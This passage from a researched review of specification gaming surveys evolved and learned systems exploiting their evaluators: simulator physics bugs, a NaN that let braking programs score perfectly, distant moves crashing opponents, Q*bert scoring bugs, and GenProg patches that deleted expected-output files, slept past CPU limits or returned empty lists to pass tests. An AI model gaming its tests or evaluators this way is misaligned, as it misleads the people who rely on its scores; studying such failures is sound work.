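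The team increased the damping at ground contact, which removes energy from the bounce. They also raised the minimum size of a creature and adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less. Both of these changes keep the time step short. Vibration was still a legitimate way to move. One of the common gaits in the published results is the "Jitter", in which a long robot bounces its back section up and down to push itself forward. Nobody could tell from the distance score alone whether a bounce was legitimate or had wrongly gained energy from the ground.

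The robots were simpler than Sims's creatures. They had no sensors or neurons, and their muscle cells expanded and contracted at a preset rate. To exploit the error, a robot needed a body with few cells and some movement that pushed them into the ground. It could not detect the ground or represent how often the simulator checked for it. But the number of cells in its body set the length of the time step, and therefore how often those checks happened.

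### Engines from outside the laboratory

Evolved creatures can also break commercial physics engines. Sims wrote his own physics code, but Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs with a commercial engine from MathEngine, where they worked at the time. They usually used a time step of 0.05 seconds. Although they tried to limit the forces at the joints, creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to simulate accurately at that step. Numerical errors accumulated until the part of the engine that holds joints together failed to find a solution, and the creature "exploded", its body parts flying off in random directions.

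Taylor and Massey had to add their own checks because of the explosions. MathEngine's software issued warnings when such a failure was close, so they counted each creature's warnings and stopped the trial if the count passed a threshold. They also stopped any trial in which a creature moved implausibly fast. A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable but every trial slower. A newer version of MathEngine later worked better for them, but they found weaknesses in every engine they tried, including the rival engine Havok. They concluded that anyone evolving creatures would probably need such checks with any engine.

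Thomas Ray, who also used MathEngine, welcomed some effects of the same fault. He selected creatures by how they looked, and he deliberately kept some whose body parts flew apart and then came back together, rejecting only those whose parts never did. Ray's creatures were not exploits, because broken physics was part of what he wanted.

Later researchers also guarded against instability. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011), which used the Open Dynamics Engine, discarded bodies likely to cause numerical instability before giving them a trial. In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), the robot's controller can change its commands only every fifth time step, to limit high-frequency movements that might make the simulation unstable. This directly restricts the fast twitching that the swimmers exploited,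 whereas Sims's published simulator shortened the time step when the error grew.

Game engines have similar faults. In NERO, a 2005 video game, players train a team of robots that evolve during play. Players are encouraged to put walls around the robots so that the robots learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine that let a robot climb a wall by repeating certain movements against it. They say that the robots evolved the wiggle consistently, so it was probably easy to find. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around walls.

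### Carbon atoms at a single point

Errors in simulated physics can also come from sources other than time steps. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the energy between carbon atoms, and Punch's genetic algorithm searched for arrangements with the lowest total energy. It returned very low-energy arrangements in which all the atoms occupied the same point in space.

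A formula can be accurate at every distance at which atoms normally sit and still fail badly at distances that no real atom reaches. One standard formula for the energy between two atoms a distance *r* apart, the Buckingham potential, shows how:

energy = *A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶

The first term is repulsion and the second attraction. As *r* shrinks towards zero, the repulsion levels off at *A* while the attraction grows without limit, so the formula gives two atoms at the same point an energy of minus infinity. Lehman and colleagues do not give the formula that the physicists used, and its flaw may have been different. Either way, this is an extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, since the search left the region where the model had been reliable. A candidate only had to list the same position for every atom. If the energy also falls smoothly as the atoms crowd together, every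 small move inward improves the candidate's score.

The physicists changed the model to rule out overlapping atoms, but this fixed only one of its errors. When Punch's team reran it, the search again found arrangements with very low energy, this time by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes the same sequence in a search for three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that collect more sunlight over a day than flat ones do. The first high scorers were about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The researchers added a check that every panel connects to the ground through its neighbours. The next high scorers contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping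 panels. The simulator traced rays of light to find shadows, and at such tiny gaps its arithmetic failed to register solid panels, so light passed through them and the simulator counted it more than once. After the researchers fixed this too, the best design with the same panel area as an earlier human design beat it by 2.9%. A language model read each candidate program and proposed the changes, so the variation was not blind, but the faults were of the same kind as Punch's.

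### Exploits in current simulators

*The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) identifies the exploitation of simulator flaws as the risk of evolving robot controllers in simulation, and gives careful validation and added noise as the usual remedies. Much of the current evidence, however, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward. *Physical AI* (2026) lists several faults that a learned controller can exploit, including overlapping objects, false impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. The length of the time step, the shapes used for collisions, the solver's tolerance and the softness of contacts determine which of these faults it can exploit.

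How far simulated objects sink into each other under load is partly a design choice, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) notes in its comparison of physics engines. In one test with a model of the humanoid robot Atlas, the widely used engine MuJoCo let the robot overlap the floor by tens of millimetres, while another engine, Dojo, kept it above the floor. Few of the engines' own papers report a penetration depth, so a designer often cannot look up how much overlap a simulator leaves open to an exploit like that of the soft robots.

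*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes a well-known game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo between two teams of learning agents. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was on the ground. The hiders learned to put ramps out of the seekers' reach by pushing them into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall. The box-surfing error was in how the designers let agents move, while the ramp error was in the contact physics, much like the faults behind Sims's jumpers and Cheney's robots.

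Faster simulators make rare bugs easier to find. *Physical AI* cites a reported speedup of two to three orders of magnitude from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs physics and training together on a graphics processor. If one random candidate in a million triggers a bug, a run of Sims's system would have a 2.4% chance of triggering it at least once, and a hundred times as many independent tries would raise that chance to 91%.

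Contact errors can also lower a score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined robot benchmarks built on MuJoCo and on PhysX, another common engine. It found that a robot often put an object in the right place, but the engine then violently pushed it out and the benchmark recorded a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, which points to the simulator as the cause. The study's remedy is to replay each suspect trial with a limit on how fast the engine can push overlapping bodies apart. Such errors would be hard to notice in an evolutionary run, because selection discards the candidates they penalize and keeps those that errors help.

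Some simulators are now neural networks trained to imitate a world from recordings of it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained such a network on the video game *Doom*. They evolved a small controller to survive inside the imitation, using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a probability distribution and shifts it towards the best scorers. Some controllers moved in a way that kept the imitation's monsters from ever shooting a fireball and made fireballs vanish as they began to form, which would not have worked in the real game.

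This controller had more access to its simulator than any of the evolved creatures did. It received the network's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to seeing the game engine's internal memory. This helps explain why it found the flaw so efficiently. But the controller was a very small network that turned the current state directly into a move. It did not use the simulator to predict the results of several moves and pick the best, and it had no information about how the imitation differed from the real game.

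## Errors in arithmetic, memory and hardware

Besides errors in simulated physics, an evaluator can go wrong because of limits in its arithmetic, memory or hardware, which designers rarely think about. Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, encountered one of these limits in 1997 while evolving programs that brake aircraft.

### Aircraft that stopped without force

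Software that has to keep working when part of it fails can run several versions of a program and let them vote, so that the majority overrules a faulty version. This helps only if the versions fail on different inputs, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) proposed evolving the versions with a genetic algorithm whose candidates are computer programs, and changing the search settings from run to run to make the versions differ.

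His test problem was a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable attached to tape on two drums, and a computer sets how hard the brakes press on the drums. The aircraft could weigh from 4,000 to 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. A program had to stop each aircraft near a target distance, before the tape reached its limit at 335 metres. It also had to keep the force on the cable below 360 kilonewtons (kN), the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g, and the pull on the aircraft's hook within what the airframe could bear.

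The task was hard because the program did not receive the aircraft's mass. If the target is 275 metres, as in one of Feldt's other experiments, stopping the most energetic aircraft takes an average force of about 320 kN, which would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at more than 8 g. The program received the length of cable that had run out and measurements such as the drum's speed, and every 10 metres it returned a brake pressure for the next 10. To do well, it had to adjust to the mass indirectly, based on how the aircraft slowed down.

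In Feldt's *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, all the programs could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and in some runs they could also use comparisons, sines and exponentials. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested each program on 25 simulated landings. The evaluator added penalty points for each kind of failure, so a perfect program scored zero. An aircraft that overran the limit added 80% of the maximum overrun penalty to its program's score, plus up to another 20% depending on how fast it was still moving. The variable part gave partial credit to programs that had almost stopped the aircraft.

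Feldt expected progress to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately and seemed to brake even heavy bombers with ease. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Lehman and colleagues trace the scores to the calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. Some programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number "rolled over" to zero and the evaluator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

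To see how roll-over works, suppose a simulator stores force as a 16-bit whole number, in units of 10 newtons. This format can hold 65,536 values, from 0 to 65,535. The number 65,536 needs a seventeenth bit, which the computer drops, leaving sixteen zeros. For larger numbers, the stored value counts up again from zero, like an old car's mileage counter after 99,999.

| True force | In units of 10 newtons | Number stored | Result of a check against 360 kN |
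|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kN | 30,000 | 30,000 | within the limit |
| 500 kN | 50,000 | 50,000 | over the limit |
| 655.36 kN | 65,536 | 0 | within the limit, with no force at all |
| 1,000 kN | 100,000 | 34,464 | within the limit |

With this evaluator, a program that brakes much too hard scores better than one that brakes slightly too hard.

The collection calls the bug a floating-point overflow in the story's title, but floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, do not normally roll over. The common 64-bit format reaches about 1.8 × 10^308, and any larger result becomes a special value called infinity. Infinity is greater than 360 kN, so an ordinary check would have caught it.

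Feldt, a co-author of the collection, had published a different explanation sixteen years earlier. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) reports that the evolving programs got a perfect score by outputting "NotANumber" at a crucial step in the simulation. This is another special floating-point value, usually written NaN, for results with no meaning, such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number comes out false. NaN would therefore pass if the evaluator penalized only forces that tested as greater than 360 kN, but fail if it penalized every force that did not test as less than 360 kN.

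The two accounts may describe the same error. Feldt's evaluator looked at the largest force during each landing. Programs often find a maximum by starting from zero and replacing the stored value whenever a larger one appears. NaN never counts as larger, so the recorded maximum would stay at zero. This is a guess, because neither account gives the faulty code. But according to Feldt's papers, the programs calculated in floating-point numbers, the only format that has NaN, so his earlier account is more likely.

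NaN would also explain why the scores improved so quickly. A program could produce it by dividing (speed − speed) by itself, unless the system blocked such divisions. Among 1,000 random programs built from the four arithmetic operations, some would probably contain such an expression. Roll-over would have been harder to reach by small steps, because penalties apply to every force between the limit and the point where the number wraps round.

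Feldt corrected the fault, checked the rest of the simulator for similar ones and restarted the experiment. The results he then published were much less impressive. He tested the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 landings. On average these programs failed 13% of the landings, and the best failed 3.9%. On 22 of the landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed. He concluded in his thesis that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

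The fault was a particular problem for Feldt, who wanted programs that fail in different ways. He warned that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it judges every program the search develops, which makes it "a single point of failure". If 80 separate runs all use an evaluator that rewards NaN, all 80 can end with the same flaw, and a vote among the winners will not remove it. Changing the search settings makes the programs more varied but does not remove the shared error.

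Feldt saw a use for this and, in his thesis, designed a workbench that evolves test cases for a programmer's code and shows the programmer any that reveal unfamiliar behaviour. A small case study found faults in both a piece of software and its specification. He did not compare the method with random testing, so the study does not show how much evolution contributed. The work was an early contribution to what is now called search-based software engineering.

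### A distant move in five-in-a-row

Also in 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe, on a board with no edges. Lehman and colleagues report that most of the entries used conventional search. One entry was a neural network evolved with SANE, a method that researchers had earlier used for the board game Othello. The network took the board as input and output the position of its next move.

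The network's output units were exponential so that they could specify squares over a wide range. If a unit receives a signal of 5, it outputs e^5, or about 148. A signal of 10 gives about 22,026. A modest change in the network's connections could therefore move its choice from a nearby square to one thousands of squares away.

Evolution produced networks that won many games by immediately playing a very distant move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. If an opponent stores a square board using one byte for each position, a move 148 squares away in both directions needs about 22 kilobytes, and a move 22,026 squares away needs about 485 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

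A score that records only wins and losses was enough to select this behaviour, because a forfeit and a line of five both add one win. An early network might play ten competent programs and lose to all of them. If a mutation makes its first move distant enough to crash three opponents, it now has three wins and outranks every network that has yet to win. Because the opponents had different memory limits, a more distant move could crash more of them, so the score could also reward gradual progress. The same move would waste a turn against a program that stored only the occupied squares.

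The network received the positions of the pieces but no information about its opponents' memory, and selection kept the connections that happened to give large outputs. The error was in the other students' code, which became part of the evaluator once the score depended on playing against it. The rules of the game were not at fault, since a distant square was a possible move on a board without edges, and the rule that a crashed program forfeits was sensible.

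### Two bugs in Q*bert

Software that people have used for decades can contain similar faults. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player hops a character around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube it lands on and avoiding enemies. In work published in 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to play the game, with the screen's pixels as input and the next move as output.

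The team used a simple evolution strategy, a decades-old method. In its basic form, the program keeps one set of network weights and makes a batch of copies, adding small random numbers to every weight. It plays the game with each copy, then moves its own weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. As in Sims's system, the program picks the random changes without regard to their effect on the score.

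Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the evolved players exploited. In the one that was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it instead of finishing the first level. The game awards points for killing the enemy but does not take a life from the player. The player can repeat the trick until the trial ends at 100,000 frames, which is about 28 minutes of play at the Atari's 60 frames per second.

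Nobody had reported the other bug. If the player completes the first level through a particular sequence of moves, the game does not advance to the second. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the player gains points rapidly while moving about with no apparent aim. This raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of a different version of the game said they had not known of the bug either.

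The game's score counter rolls over to zero after 99,999, so it must have done this about nine times on the way to a million. The researchers must have added up the points as the player earned them. If they had read only the final number on the screen, they could have recorded a score lower than that of a player who did not use the exploit. The rollover probably did not contribute to the exploit, but an evaluator that handled it badly would have hidden the exploit.

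The enemy trick gives partial credit, since every repetition earns more points. The steps leading to the blinking platforms also earn points, because each newly coloured cube scores and completing the level requires colouring them all. Selection for ordinary play therefore brings networks close to triggering this bug, and they only have to hit on the right order of moves by chance. Once the platforms blink, the player needs little further skill. The collection does not report how many runs found either bug.

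Unlike Sims's creatures, these networks may have received the score as input, because the game displays it on the screen. Even so, like the *Doom* controller, each network turned its input directly into a move.

The player's million points met the usual objective in this kind of research, which is to get the highest game score. But researchers use these games to measure how well a method learns to play, and a score gained by wandering among blinking platforms is poor evidence of that.

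### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a physical chip rather than in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which is made of many small cells whose connections a user can change by loading new settings. Each candidate was a set of connections, and the task was to tell a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. Lehman and colleagues report that after 5,000 generations the algorithm had found a circuit that did this perfectly.

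When Thompson disabled the cells that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, although those cells should have had no effect. They seem to have influenced the rest through some form of electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also worked only at laboratory temperatures and relied on small manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip.

Nothing was broken in Thompson's experiment. Engineers usually treat the kind of chip he used as a set of switches that are either on or off and affect one another only through their wires. This simplification makes designs predictable, and chip makers try to keep it true under normal use. But the silicon also has continuous voltages, stray fields and a temperature. Thompson's algorithm loaded the settings, measured the output and ranked the circuits, so any physical effect that improved the output could raise a circuit's rank, whether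 or not the simplified model included it.

How good the circuit was therefore depends on where Thompson wanted it to work, which the score did not include. The circuit earned its score if he wanted a detector for that chip in that room. If he wanted a design to copy onto other chips and use in other places, much of the score came from conditions that would not recur, which is an error in the terms of the previous sections. The algorithm would have received the same scores in either case. Test conditions can also make selection favour robustness. Feldt describes later work in which Thompson and Paul Layzell varied the conditions during evolution and obtained circuits that tolerated changes in temperature, although no fitness function included temperature.

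Evolution can also exploit an implicit feature of the evaluator and still produce a correct solution. Babak Hodjat used an evolutionary system called EC-Star to produce rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals according to an address. Lehman and colleagues recount that the evolved rule sets seemed too small to do the job, so the team suspected an exploit and tested one on every possible input. Such a test is feasible because a multiplexer with three address lines and eight data lines, for example, has only 2^11, or 2,048, possible inputs. The rules passed every case. The software applied them in a fixed order, and they relied on this order for part of their logic, so they might fail in software that applied them in a different order.

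In another of the collection's stories, David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and a change they made to the simulator caused evolution to take five times as long. A bug in the change had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks turned the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round a little by inertia, and they repeated this until the arm reached the target. The slow progress was a sign of a problem, as unexpectedly quick success had been for Feldt, but the scores alone would not have shown the researchers that the motor was disabled.

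## Fitness functions satisfied without doing the task

Sims's twitching swimmers and Feldt's braking programs scored well because the evaluator calculated something incorrectly. An evaluator can also calculate everything correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because its fitness function measures something that usually accompanies the task but can occur without it. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. They also note that satisfying a rule as written is often simpler than doing what its author intended.

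### Falling creatures and towers

Sims scored his land creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. Some instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and a few somersaulted, which carried them further.

A simple model shows why height raised the score. Suppose a creature is a straight pole of height *H* whose foot grips the ground while it topples. Its centre of mass starts above the foot and ends up *H*/2 to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is *H*/20 per second. A two-metre pole averages 0.1 metres per second and a four-metre pole 0.2. If the pole rolled end over end for another half-turn, it would travel three times as far. Toppling needs no muscles or neurons, while crawling needs joints, muscles and signals that work together.

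Sims changed the trial so that scoring began only after the simulation had run without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass sank to a stable minimum height. Any tall creature that could not stand by itself fell over during this period. Without friction, nothing pushes a falling body sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down and the creature starts the trial with no horizontal speed from the fall. The rule leaves a small gap because a tall creature with a broad base could stand through the settling period and then tip itself over with its muscles, though Sims does not report a creature that did this.

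Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's work with a different simulator and a new algorithm. His algorithm, proposed in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008), starts with minimal structures and gradually adds to them. Lehman and colleagues describe what happened when he used his system to evolve jumping creatures.

He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If a jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, it rises from 7.5 cm to about 14.5 cm. A motionless 30 cm tower scores higher because its centre of gravity is at 15 cm.

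Krčah then tried to remove the advantage of height. He identified the block closest to the ground at the start and scored the creature by the greatest distance between that block and the ground during the test, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times higher than before. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they fell head first instead of jumping. Each creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground, and the foot, which was the block Krčah was measuring, swung up into the air as the head came down.

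The kick probably took little effort, because the heavy part of the body fell while a light part rose, whereas a jump has to lift the whole body. If the tenfold gain is relative to the 7 cm jumps, the foot rose about 70 cm.

Krčah's second rule differs only slightly from the one Sims used for jumping. Sims measured the height of whichever part of the creature was lowest at each moment, while Krčah measured the height of the part that had been lowest at the start. Under Sims's rule, the somersaulting pole would lose its points as its head neared the ground, though it might still earn some in mid-fall, after its foot had left the ground and before its head reached it.

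### Patches that pass the tests

The same thing happens when the candidates are pieces of software and the fitness function is a set of tests. GenProg, which Stephanie Forrest, Westley Weimer and others introduced in 2009, uses evolution to repair faulty programs. Each candidate is a patch, a list of edits that delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the program, on the assumption that the program often already contains the code needed for a repair. The user supplies at least one test that the faulty program fails, along with others that it passes and that a repair must not break. The more tests a patched program passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

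MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a patch that made the program always return an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the patch passed. It would have failed a second check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

In another experiment, the fitness function scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the comparison code gave a perfect score when it found no file to compare with. From then on, every candidate got a perfect score, whether or not it worked.

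A third group of patches got around a limit on processor time, which the researchers had set to stop programs from running forever. Some patched programs slept indefinitely, and because a sleeping program uses no processor time, they never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Lehman and colleagues report that in each case the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour, and GenProg eventually produced improved programs. These cases show that a test suite can contain such loopholes, but not how often GenProg's patches rely on them.

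### How many of GenProg's patches were correct

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large open-source C programs. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and two colleagues at MIT downloaded the 414 published patches for those defects. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran the tests and compared the program's output with the correct output. They then checked whether each patch that passed fixed the defect. For each patch they judged incorrect, they found a test in the existing suite that exposed the fault or wrote one themselves.

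They did the same for two related systems, AE and RSRepair. AE tries to recognize equivalent patches. RSRepair, which Qi, Mao and colleagues published in 2014, tries random patches without evolution. (Yuhua Qi led the 2014 study, and Zichao Qi led the 2015 one.) The MIT team also built its own system, Kali, which can only remove functionality from a program. It deletes a statement, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early.

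| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 | – |
| Patches that passed every test | 110 | 44 | 27 | – |
| Of these, equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 | all, by design |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Defects with a patch that passed every test | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

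GenProg had therefore correctly repaired 2 defects, not 55. Its patches failed in two separate ways.

Most of the patches, 304 of 414, failed at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed. The test code checked for something weaker than correct output, which Qi and colleagues call a weak proxy. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with an exit code of zero, which conventionally signals success. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted, 137 produced wrong output on the tests. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts, so the weakness predated their use in evolution.

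The tests for the programming language PHP had a more unusual flaw. GenProg was repairing the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. The script that tested each patched interpreter was itself written in PHP and ran on that same interpreter. GenProg also ignored the part of the status returned by the operating system that records a crash, so a patch could pass by making the interpreter crash while it ran the test script.

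Of the 110 patches that did pass every test, 104 had the same effect as deleting one line or block of code, or as making a function or the whole program stop early. Qi and colleagues often found that only the failing test covered the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty check for numbers too large for libtiff to handle, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine.

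GenProg's fitness function gives a correct repair no advantage over a deletion that passes all the tests. Both score the maximum, and the search stops at whichever it reaches first. For most of the 105 defects only one test failed, so the unpatched program already scored one point less than a perfect patch, and nothing in between could earn partial credit. Kali never had more than 1,700 possible edits to try for any defect, so if one of them passes the tests, a search through single edits will find it within 1,700 tries. If the correct repair needs two edits of the same kind, there are up to about 1.4 million pairs to search. Many correct repairs also need new code, which deletions can't supply.

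Deletion is sometimes the right repair. For two of the three defects that Kali fixed correctly, the human developers had also fixed the bug by deleting an "if" statement. The researchers therefore couldn't judge the 104 deletions wrong just because they were deletions, and had to check what each one removed.

### Stronger tests and random search

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct repairs, which suggests that weak tests were not the whole problem. Qi and colleagues repaired the test code and added tests that exposed the incorrect patches. They then reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had produced an incorrect patch. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to catch these, GenProg produced no patches.

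Closing the loopholes therefore did not lead the search to real repairs, at least for these defects. One likely reason is that GenProg could not have written most of the repairs, because it builds patches only from statements already in the program. Another system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Qi and colleagues also point to the lack of partial credit, arguing that with only one failing test, genetic search can easily turn into random search.

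In the 2014 study, Yuhua Qi and colleagues compared GenProg with RSRepair, which uses random search, on 24 faulty versions of seven programs. On 23 of them, RSRepair tried fewer patches and ran fewer tests. All 24 defects were among the 55 that GenProg had reportedly repaired, so the selection did not put GenProg at a disadvantage. The researchers recommended comparing any proposed optimization method for repair with random search.

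The MIT team later examined the first five RSRepair patches for each of the 24 defects. For 14 defects, none of those patches passed all the tests, and only 2 defects had a correct patch. The 2014 comparison therefore mostly measured how fast each method found something that the evaluator would accept. This is disappointing as evidence about software repair, but it suggests that these exploits were common enough for random search to find without any help from selection. If one edit in 1,700 passes, for instance, 5,000 random tries have a 95% chance of finding one.

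The 2015 study also has limits. Two of its four researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were developing rival repair systems, including SPR. The team decided which patches were correct, although other researchers can check those decisions because it published the patches and the tests that expose the incorrect ones. The benchmark was hard because, by the team's reading, 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did, not bugs. GenProg's developers had assembled it to be large and unbiased, but other programs may have better tests, and Qi and colleagues expect deletion to succeed less often where the tests cover more of the faulty feature.

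Durieux and others found a similar pattern in a separate evaluation of GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 defects in Java programs. Of the 42 test-passing patches they examined by hand, only 8 were undoubtedly correct. GenProg's developers knew about the errors in the test code and were working on them when the MIT study appeared. Later experiments were somewhat more favorable to GenProg. They showed that it finds more correct patches, in fewer tries, when it starts with a more accurate list of the lines likely to be at fault, and that additional tests help produce such a list. The 2018 collection by Lehman, Weimer and others still describes GenProg as often successful. That is hard to reconcile with correctly fixing 2 defects out of 105, unless success means passing the tests or refers to other sets of programs.

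### A pattern in the order of the food

A test can also have a regularity that its designer did not notice. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Their networks could change their own connections during a lifetime. The researchers showed each network a series of objects several times, and it had to choose which to eat, receiving a reward for food and a punishment for poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible each generation, so a network could not inherit the answers and was supposed to learn them.

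Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory inputs. Lehman and colleagues compare them to a blind person who can identify poisonous mushrooms by colour. The objects had always alternated between food and poison, so a network only had to reverse its most recent reward to decide whether to eat. After eating food, it refused the poison that came next and ate the object after that.

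The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order. With equal amounts of food and poison, strict alternation is then right half the time, no better than guessing.

Unlike Sims's creatures, these networks used information about the evaluator, because they received the reward during the trial. Their connections encoded a correct prediction about the test, that the next object would be the opposite of the last. Over many generations, selection had kept connections that happened to fit this pattern, without the networks working it out and deciding to rely on it. Unvarying tests can also select for candidates that behave differently under test than elsewhere, as happened with some organisms in Avida.

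### Limits that nobody wrote down

Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses, a standard problem in optics. An earlier search with a different method had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design was twice as good as either and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

No optical engineer would propose a lens that thick, which may be why nobody had thought to forbid it. A limit on thickness would exclude it, but Lehman and colleagues do not say whether the team added one or how well evolution did within a sensible limit. The factor of two is therefore weak evidence about whether evolution is a better way to design lenses.

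Marc Schoenauer and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each rock layout the algorithm proposed with a standard criterion from geology, based on how well the waves lined up. *Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) reports layouts that satisfied this criterion almost perfectly but were physically absurd, chaotic piles of angular rocks. An expert who saw them said that nobody with even the smallest experience of seismic data could accept them as a solution.

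Many different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, and the criterion did not measure whether an arrangement was plausible. Geologists could use it safely because they applied it only to layouts that already looked like real ground, but the evolutionary algorithm used it without that restriction. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms this is an extremal failure, since the search went to layouts that no geologist would have tested. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, which discusses the same kind of seismic problem, concludes that experts' unstated common-sense assumptions have to be built into the algorithm explicitly. The lens problem can be fixed by adding one number, but the seismic problem requires a description of what real ground looks like, either as a penalty in the fitness function or as a restriction on the layouts the algorithm can propose.

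### A robot that walked on its elbows

An unforeseen way of satisfying a rule can also be useful to the designers. In work published in 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from a broken leg or motor in less than two minutes. They first evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation, so that a damaged robot would have alternatives to try. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best one it finds in each.

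The researchers sorted the gaits by the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and scored them by speed. They assumed that the category for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. When the algorithm filled it, they watched the video and saw a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The evaluator in Cully's experiment ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial because the team wanted to measure the steady gait rather than the starting position. Foot contact with the ground before the flip therefore did not count, which allowed the gait to qualify. Sims had also begun scoring late, to stop his creatures from benefiting from their starting position.

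Sims's rule rewarded covering ground quickly, and a creature did so by falling. Cully's rule also required that no foot touch the ground, and a robot met it by turning over and walking on its elbows. Both results satisfied the rules in ways the designers had not thought of. Sims wanted walking, so he changed his rule, but Cully's team wanted a wide range of ways to move, including some for a robot with useless feet. Lehman and colleagues list the falling creatures among badly specified fitness functions and the elbow gait among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. The same gait would have been an exploit if the team had been studying how robots walk on their feet.

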